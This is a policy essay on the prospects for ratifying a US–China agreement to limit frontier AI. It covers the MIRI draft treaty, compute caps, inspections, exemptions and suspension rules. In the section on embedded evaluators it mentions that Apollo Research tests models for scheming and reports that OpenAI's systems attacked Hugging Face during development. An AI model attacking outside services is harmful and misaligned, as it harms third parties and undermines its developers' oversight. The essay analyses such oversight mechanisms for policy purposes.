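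The most likely objection to a cap is that it would give up the American lead in computing power. Supporters could reply that a cap would also stop China from building the most dangerous systems, which export controls can only delay. That reply depends on verification that can detect Chinese cheating.

Daley considers a milder bargain to prevent surprise, in which each side would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors watch it, but neither would have to stop. Daley thinks both sides might want this if they expected to keep developing AI and did not expect a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the country in front would have little reason to give warning. Many American senators believe in protecting the lead above almost everything else.

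If the declarations came without monitors, the president could probably agree to them without congressional approval, as Ronald Reagan did in 1988 when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of long-range missile launches. Congress would only need to require developers to report their plans. Declarations would be less useful without checks, but a false one could still embarrass a government if its rival later found the undeclared data centre.

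### The draft agreement against superintelligence

The most complete proposal for a halt is the MIRI draft, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. It would stop development towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in every other state.

The central rules limit the calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

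- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Nobody may add more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training to an existing model.
- Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs advance approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.

The ban would start at a hundredth of the amount of training computation at which Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. This threshold is also below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. MIRI's team set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

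The limit is so low that even small groups of chips could reach it, in under three hours with 100,000 H100s, about 12 days with 1,000, and two years with 16. The draft therefore covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them at declared sites under continuous monitoring. To move them, owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. If verifiers couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

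Each state would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters, bring them to declared sites and submit a register, but the draft's timetable allows up to two years to locate clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Most states would probably break the 120-day rule, and American senators would be voting for a promise that the government could not expect to keep. A longer deadline for small clusters would solve this but give a cheating state more time to hide chips.

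Any cap on operations weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The draft puts the historical improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> four years from now. The draft would therefore ban some research into better training methods and more efficient chips, including publishing, teaching or funding it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers to check compliance. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 relevant researchers.

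The table marks how hard Congress would find the main articles.

| Article | What it requires | Likeliest objection | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| V–VI | Declared sites for chips; monitored production and sales | Cost, and compensation for owners | Hard |
| VII | Continuous checks on chip use, possibly with remote shut-off | Foreign reach into American computers | Hard |
| X | Whistleblower protection; up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each state | China could block inspections of itself | Hard |
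| III, XIV | Changes to limits and amendments without new ratification | Congress loses its say | Hard |
| IV | Approval of medium-sized training runs by American and Chinese inspectors | A Chinese veto over American companies | Hardest |
| VIII–IX | Research bans and interviews | Freedom of speech | Hardest |
| XII | Acceptance of sabotage or military strikes against violators | Consent to attacks on American soil | Hardest |
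| XV | Surrender of large chip clusters on leaving | No practical way out | Hardest |

Article IV would let a Chinese inspector inside an American company refuse written approval for a training run, even one below the ban's threshold. Soviet inspectors never had power over what American factories made. A president might accept this if both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other, but 67 senators seem very unlikely to do so now.

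A treaty can't override the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and it is unclear how far Congress may ban the publication of privately made discoveries. Since 1946 American law has treated much nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict because much of it is already public and most takes place in companies and universities.

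Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, members would agree not to treat a justified strike on an illegal AI project as aggression. The draft cites the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those attacks also led Iran's parliament to suspend inspections. Because the article covers strikes on members as well as outsiders, opponents in the Senate could fairly say that it contemplates Chinese strikes on American data centres.

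A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would remain open to attack if it resumed forbidden work. These terms address the problem that ended the Iran deal, which a new president could leave with few immediate consequences, but they could also prevent ratification. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

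The rule on challenge inspections has the opposite fault, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. The governing council must agree on each inspection, and those two countries would be its only initial members. American senators might like that power for the United States, but they would not like China having it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

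MIRI's team does not expect governments to adopt the draft agreement soon. It concedes that the political will is missing and that the United States would have to give up its lead. It suggests starting with joint declarations, hotlines and chip tracking, then adding yearly confidential disclosures and notice of large training runs, and only later negotiating limits. Congress could probably support much of the early work without committing itself to the later stages.

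### The case against limiting American AI

Some opponents object to a treaty limiting American AI even before considering how to verify it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that American security and the spread of liberal values depend on keeping the lead in AI. They say rivals would use binding limits on the United States as a chance to catch up. They also think authoritarian states will break such agreements whenever their security or prosperity is at stake.

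They also object that people disagree about what "safe" AI means, even within one country, and that rules on what models may do could restrict speech. They add that verification would probably require access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse. Nuclear weapons were easier to control, they argue, because their components were scarce, expensive or hard to move, whereas the cost of training AI is changing fast.

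The access objection is strong and is the main reason workload checks rate as unlikely to pass. The objection about the meaning of "safe" is weaker against a chip register or a cap on operations, because neither requires governments to agree on what a model should output. The claim about authoritarian states goes too far. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors. This suggests that checks matter at least as much as the type of government.

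The two sides disagree mainly about where the danger comes from. Those who most fear China getting ahead see limits as dangerous and a faster American industry as the best protection. Others most fear that a company will lose control of a system more capable than its makers. An American lead offers little protection against that, because the system could come from an American company. Both sides agree that the United States should not stop alone. MIRI's team estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

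McBride and Thierer object to binding limits, so better inspections would not win over senators who share their view. But the two accept that governments should talk about AI safety, and legislators who agree with them could still support incident notices.

### How far to trust the forecast

There are few past cases to learn from, and counting only the treaties that reached a final Senate vote makes agreements look easier to pass than they are. Presidents signed seven main nuclear treaties with verification rules between 1974 and 2010, which makes eight attempts if the Threshold Test Ban counts twice, once for its original terms and once for its new protocol. Six came to a final Senate vote and five passed (83 per cent). SALT II and the original Threshold Test Ban never got a vote, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to five in eight. Adding the anti-satellite talks and the protocol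 on biological weapons, which never produced a treaty to submit, lowers it to five in ten.

Officials have dropped an unknown number of treaty ideas because they knew the Senate would refuse, and negotiators shaped the successful treaties to win votes. A proposal that researchers write without the Senate in mind, such as the MIRI draft, will have worse chances than treaties that survived years of domestic bargaining.

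The nuclear cases may also be poor guides to data centres. Most nuclear inspections under treaties with Moscow took place at military sites or factories that made weapons for the government. The Pentagon could order its own bases to cooperate and had contracts with the factories. A data-centre law would affect private owners with customers, lobbyists and lawyers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, but it is only one case, and the chemical industry had helped write its rules. The grades for inspections and sensors are therefore less certain than those for notices or a halt.

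The grades could be too pessimistic if a serious AI accident changed what legislators feared. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it took effect the next month. But they did not accept compulsory international safety inspections. A serious AI accident might therefore speed up approval of incident notices, which would probably pass anyway, but do little for the measures whose passage is in doubt.

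The AI incidents of 2026 similarly won Republican support for domestic rules but not for a verified agreement with China. A larger accident that investigators traced to an American company's model could make inspections and sensors likely to pass, and might make a cap possible. An attack that Americans blamed on China would probably increase support for chip controls but reduce it for inspections, as the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh reduced support for inspections in Iran's parliament.

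## How agreements can be designed to survive legislatures

Negotiators could improve an agreement's chances of surviving legislatures by choosing when legislators join the talks, who inspects, which sites are exempt and what happens if a parliament suspends access. All these choices affect how much inspectors learn about a country.

### What inspectors learn, and what else they learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their arms mainly because of the transparency-security trade-off, the risk that checks which prove compliance may also expose secrets. They trace this trade-off through Iraq's weapons programmes, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War, arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

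After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore never became confident that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which spies could count.

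Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a game between a state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period. τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort if it doesn't succeed. The effort costs k, G is how much better off a newly armed cheater is than one whose deal has collapsed, and δ discounts the future.

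If S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 50 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the right-hand side is 4. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the left-hand side is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. With an even chance it is 5.5, and the deal holds. The two sides are equal at a one-in-three chance.

If satellites and spies can't detect cheating reliably enough to deter it, the state has to admit inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak, which makes attacking it more attractive. If every inspection good enough to deter cheating also reveals too much about those weaknesses, no deal is safe for both sides.

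For AI, the secrets at risk include commercial and technical information that could help a rival catch up. The table gives a rough guide to what each check would reveal.

| Check | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Whether the declared chips are there | The site's layout and power supply, which would help a saboteur |
| Power and network readings | Whether many chips are working together on one job | When a company is training a new model |
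| Re-running logged work | Whether the jobs match the declaration | Code, data and training methods |
| Model tests | What a model can do | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Staff interviews | Undeclared projects | Anything else the staff know |

Negotiators can protect a secret by leaving it out of the agreement, but opponents may then attack the omission. The INF Treaty required each side to destroy missiles but let it keep the warheads, partly to hide sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors. Time reported that Senator Helms, who was trying to delay the treaty, called it a "trigger for nuclear holocaust" because the Soviets might aim the warheads at the United States again.

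Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control mostly follows from the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets, because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, an inspection method that revealed less would also win more votes. But in 2003 the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification rules of its own, so how much verification senators demand also depends on whom they trust.

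### Senators who follow the talks

In 1985 the Senate set up the bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group to follow nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. Its purpose was to build support while the talks were still going on, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. The senators didn't negotiate, but they linked the American delegation to the Senate, and Annenberg Classroom credits that link with the INF Treaty's easy approval.

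The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the group had time to build support slowly and that its organisers let senators feel negotiators were taking their concerns seriously. An account of the INF talks in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) adds that the negotiators cultivated a core of well-informed senators throughout, but that most of Congress paid little attention until the talks were nearly over. Interest then rose, partly because 1988 was an election year and both parties wanted a treaty. The group was therefore not the only reason for the 93 to 5 vote.

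Letting legislators observe negotiations doesn't always win their support. Chuck Hagel led the senators who observed the Kyoto climate talks, but he remained a leading opponent of the protocol. The Senate later turned its Arms Control Observer Group into the National Security Working Group. Jon Kyl of Arizona helped lead that group during the New START talks and voted against the treaty.

An AI observer group would need members of the House as well, since both houses would have to pass the law that admits inspectors. It should include people who disagree, such as Van Hollen, who asked for verification, and Banks, who called a grand bargain naive. Observers are most useful before the text is final, when they can still warn negotiators that they would never accept a term, such as letting inspectors copy model weights. But more people would then know the negotiators' lowest acceptable terms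 and could leak them. The group would also be of little use if two presidents settled the terms at a summit, because its members would have no negotiations to observe.

### Paying for votes

George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia (SORT) and Obama's New START set similar limits on warheads. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz compare them in *The Ratification Premium* to show how the concessions needed for approval depend on which president signs. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called SORT flimsy and tried to strengthen its verification. The Senate rejected his attempt 50 to 45, then approved the treaty 95 to 0. Obama promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he submitted New START in May 2010 and added $4.1 billion that November.

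In one model, the president and a few expert legislators know whether the other country can be trusted, but the senator with the deciding vote doesn't. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side would cheat, so the deciding senator learns little from that president's support. A hawkish expert is less likely to support an unsafe deal, so that expert's endorsement can persuade the deciding senator even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, usually more defence spending.

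Jimmy Carter sought such an endorsement of SALT II from Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on defence. In return, Nunn and two colleagues wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and did not agree to about 4 until December 1979, two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Kreps and colleagues cite the scholar Dan Caldwell, who thinks the treaty would have passed in August, so the four months of bargaining may have done Carter more harm than the extra spending.

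Promising spending doesn't guarantee a senator's vote. Obama's officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times before he withdrew his support in November 2010. They left the spending promises in place and won over Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, instead.

Two pairs of treaties can't prove the theory. Between SORT and New START, Russia invaded Georgia, Republicans and Democrats moved further apart, and START I's inspections expired, so senators had a new inspection system to examine. Kreps and colleagues concede that they can't use their model to distinguish genuine hawkishness from a wish to deny the president a victory.

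If they are right, Trump could win approval for an AI agreement with fewer concessions than a Democrat would need for the same text, which is a reason to seek votes before January 2029. But many of the senators who distrust Trump on China are Democrats, and they would probably want tighter chip controls in exchange for their votes, which China would resist. Money for chip factories or for protecting AI companies from spies would be easier to offer because it would not change the agreement.

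The closest equivalent of Obama's modernisation funds would be money for the armed forces' own AI data centres. If the agreement also exempted those data centres from inspection, the money would give the state more uninspected computing capacity in which it could hide a forbidden training run.

### Domestic rules first

Negotiators can ask legislators for less if the country already has the necessary laws. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency could use that power to carry out the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited those chemicals, and the Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0. In 2013 the Obama administration joined a convention on mercury pollution without a vote in Congress, saying that existing American law was enough to carry it out.

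For AI, Congress could start with chip registration, incident reports and compulsory testing, which are useful whatever China does. Companies would adapt to these domestic rules, and an agreement would then mainly add an exchange of information. The law could allow American officials to share the chip register only with a government that keeps a comparable one and shares it in return. Legislators would know the terms in advance, and China would have a reason to reciprocate.

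The main drawback of legislating first is lost bargaining power, since China would have no reason to make concessions in return for something the United States was already doing. A domestic law could also make an agreement harder if Congress used it to forbid sharing the register with foreigners. And it would settle only the easier questions. If a statute let American officials inspect data centres, Congress would still have to decide separately whether to admit Chinese inspectors.

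### A trial of resident inspectors

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two American AI companies. These arrangements are the closest thing yet to a trial of resident inspection, although the evaluators are not foreign officials and no law requires the companies to admit them.

The argument for embedded evaluators resembles the argument for inspecting a weapons programme before the weapon is finished. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, made the case for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). According to Apollo Research, tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as OpenAI's systems attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because these problems arose much earlier in development.

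Anthropic has let six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, work in its offices on company equipment and use nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

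Giving evaluators wider access to Anthropic's internal information led to more redaction. For a review published in October under older terms, METR's staff read only an internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on much more inside information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the cuts were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

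METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Access to private documents also showed METR that Anthropic's private account differed from its public one, which outsiders could not have seen. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's figures.

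OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it announced assessments by the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares three of the arrangements. Its details for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

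| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, from October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | A handful of models, some internal tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
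| What the company can keep out of print | Sensitive non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm, unless Apollo can establish them independently |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether the company cut evidence, and whether the findings depended on it | What they asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the findings | How cuts and refusals to confirm limited the findings |

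Critics say OpenAI has not kept chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

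An international inspectorate should not accept some of these terms. A host that approves the inspectors, chooses the witnesses and decides which of their statements to confirm could hide a violation without openly refusing access. States can already reject individual IAEA inspectors, but an AI agreement should at least require a host to accept a minimum number from each list.

The evaluators' right to describe what is missing is worth copying. An agreement could guarantee inspectors the right to report how often a host refused access and whether a refusal stopped them from reaching a conclusion, even if they could not reveal what the host withheld. A state could still use a national security exclusion, but frequent use would be public, so legislators in other countries could judge the exclusion by how the state used it.

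Legislators at home would have a different difficulty, because most senators, like the public, would see the inspectors' verdict without the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of compute and training among the information the company cannot make public, and inspectors would need those details to check a training cap. Congress could let its intelligence committees read inspectors' full reports in private, much as Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Senate Intelligence Committee had a similar role for the Threshold Test Ban in 1990, when it told the Senate that monitoring was good enough without publishing everything it knew.

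### Inspectors from closer to home

Legislators who reject Chinese inspectors might accept American ones, or inspectors from an alliance. Euratom, which six European states founded in 1957, is the oldest example in nuclear safeguards. Its inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people that deal with civil nuclear material. If a company refuses them entry, the European Commission can seek an order from the EU's Court of Justice. Euratom's regulations apply directly in every member state, so national parliaments don't have to pass each one into law. But its inspectors can't follow material that a member is using for defence.

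During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections would amount to Western Europe inspecting itself. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA takes account of Euratom's work but keeps the right to make its own checks. This can duplicate work, since two sets of inspectors may visit the same plant.

Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals with reason to be suspicious of each other, chose to inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC. The agency has lasted more than three decades, through several changes of government in both countries. But it has also made it easier for them to stay out of the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed to accept a regional arrangement like ABACC in place of the protocol when a country wanted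 to buy enrichment technology.

An AI agreement could combine these approaches. American officials would inspect American data centres, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and a small international team would re-check a random sample of each side's work. Congress would then have to admit far fewer foreign inspectors. Each national agency might protect its own companies, as officials in Hebei protected polluting factories, so the international team would need to choose its sample without warning. Allied countries that make chips or chip-making machines could also form a joint inspectorate. But China would object as the Soviet Union did, and allied legislators would still have to decide how China could check the results.

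### What an exemption costs

Whoever inspects, legislators will probably want to exempt military and intelligence work. Even a 5 per cent exemption would leave 500,000 chips uninspected in a state with 10 million AI chips. If each does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, together they do 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> a second.

In 100 days, the exempt chips could do about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. They would reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report, in just under six days, and the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft agreement in less than an hour and a half.

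The result changes if the agreement also limits the size of each exempt cluster and forbids fast links between clusters. The state keeps all 500,000 exempt chips in every row of the table, but the last two columns show what a single cluster could do.

| Largest exempt cluster | Number of clusters | Operations by one cluster in 100 days | Time for one cluster to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
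| 500,000 chips | 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6 days |
| 50,000 chips | 10 | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 58 days |
| 10,000 chips | 50 | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 289 days |
| 1,000 chips | 500 | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.9 years |

This suggests a compromise that might pass, which is to limit the size of exempt clusters instead of the number of exempt chips. Cutting the exemption from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would remove 450,000 chips, but the remaining 50,000 could still reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. With clusters limited to 10,000 chips, a forbidden run would take five times as long, and the armed forces would keep all their exempt chips. Many military uses, such as running finished models to analyse images, don't need a large cluster.

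The ban on links matters as much as the size limit. If ten clusters of 10,000 chips worked together perfectly, they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days, and all 50 would again need only six days. Inspectors could check for links without seeing the computers, by examining the cables that leave each building and measuring the traffic. But developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so a traffic limit would have to be strict. Even unlinked clusters could run thousands of small experiments that make a later training run more efficient.

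Better training methods would also weaken the limit over time. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, as MIRI's draft estimates it has, a cluster that needed 289 days would need 96 a year later and 32 the year after. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the size limit as well as the compute threshold.

### Phases, sunsets and review dates

Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers by a vote that binds all of them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI agreement could similarly let a joint commission lower the compute threshold or the exempt cluster size within a range that legislators had approved. Going below that range, or covering a new kind of activity, would require another vote by legislators.

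American law limits this. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide, partly because treating the decision as law might give law-making power to an international body. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the range into its own statute and requiring an American agency to adopt each change.

Agreements can also introduce duties in stages. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors began visiting the lowest-risk plants only in the fourth year, so that the new inspectorate could start with the most dangerous sites. An AI agreement could begin with declarations, move to chip counts after a year and add sensors a year later. If each stage needed its own vote, the agreement would probably stall at the first. Congress could instead approve all the stages at once and let each begin once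 the president certified that China had completed the one before. A president who opposed the agreement could then stop the process by refusing to certify.

The INF Treaty's ban on missiles was permanent, but its inspections shrank from 20 short-notice visits a year to 15 and then 10, and ended in 2001 after 13 years. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, it no longer had inspectors there. Inspectors might not have found the missile anyway, since they had visited only listed sites.

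An expiration date, or sunset, can win over legislators who fear a permanent commitment. In 1968 several states, including West Germany and Italy, would not accept a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty, so negotiators gave it an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and no parliament had to ratify it again. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in 2021 without a new Senate vote, but the treaty allowed no further extension.

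Sunsets can also lose votes. Critics of the 2015 Iran deal objected that its main enrichment limits would end after 10 to 15 years, and Trump gave this as a reason for leaving. Domestic laws with sunsets can lapse because a legislature is busy. An American law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress did not revive it until November.

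In an AI agreement, it would make sense for the limits to expire sooner than the checks. A training cap could expire after five years unless the parties renewed it, which would reassure legislators who expect the technology to change. Chip registration and inspections could continue until a legislature voted to end them, so inaction would leave them in place. However, some sceptics would see checks with no end date as a trap and vote against the whole agreement.

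### When a legislature suspends access

New START let either side withdraw after three months' notice but had no clause about suspension. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes, the treaty did not specify what had to continue. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, which left both sides with less information about each other's nuclear forces.

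The 2015 Iran deal specified a penalty, the return of UN sanctions, but imposing it in 2025 only led Iran to suspend the Cairo agreement on inspections. A single, severe penalty was hard to use while inspectors still had access, and once it was used, Iran had less to lose.

Trade disputes offer a more promising model. In 2004 the European Union imposed a 5 per cent duty on some American goods because Congress had kept an export tax break that broke trade rules. The duty rose by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break that October. Legislators could see the cost growing and knew how to stop it, although many also wanted the wider tax bill that contained the repeal.

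An AI agreement could set out in advance what follows a suspension:

- Inspections continue for 60 days after the vote, so that negotiators can look for a compromise.
- The suspending state keeps recording its workloads and sends inspectors cryptographic commitments to the logs, as a stronger version of Iran's camera arrangement.
- The other side may suspend the same kind of inspection at home, but no more.
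- After the 60 days, trade penalties begin at a low level and rise each month until access resumes.

The penalties would have to hurt both countries. The United States could withhold advanced chips, and China could withhold rare-earth metals, whose export it restricted in 2025. Similarly, American law already stops nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons if it ends its IAEA safeguards, unless the president waives the rule.

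Legislators may dislike penalties that start without their consent, especially because their own country could face them. If an American president refused an inspection on security grounds, as the 1998 chemical weapons act allows for chemical inspections, China could claim that the United States had suspended access. To avoid this, the agreement could allow each state a fixed number of refusals a year and start penalties only when a state exceeded that number. A state could still save its refusals for sites where it was cheating, so inspectors would need the right to return to a refused site and examine its power records for the period they had missed.
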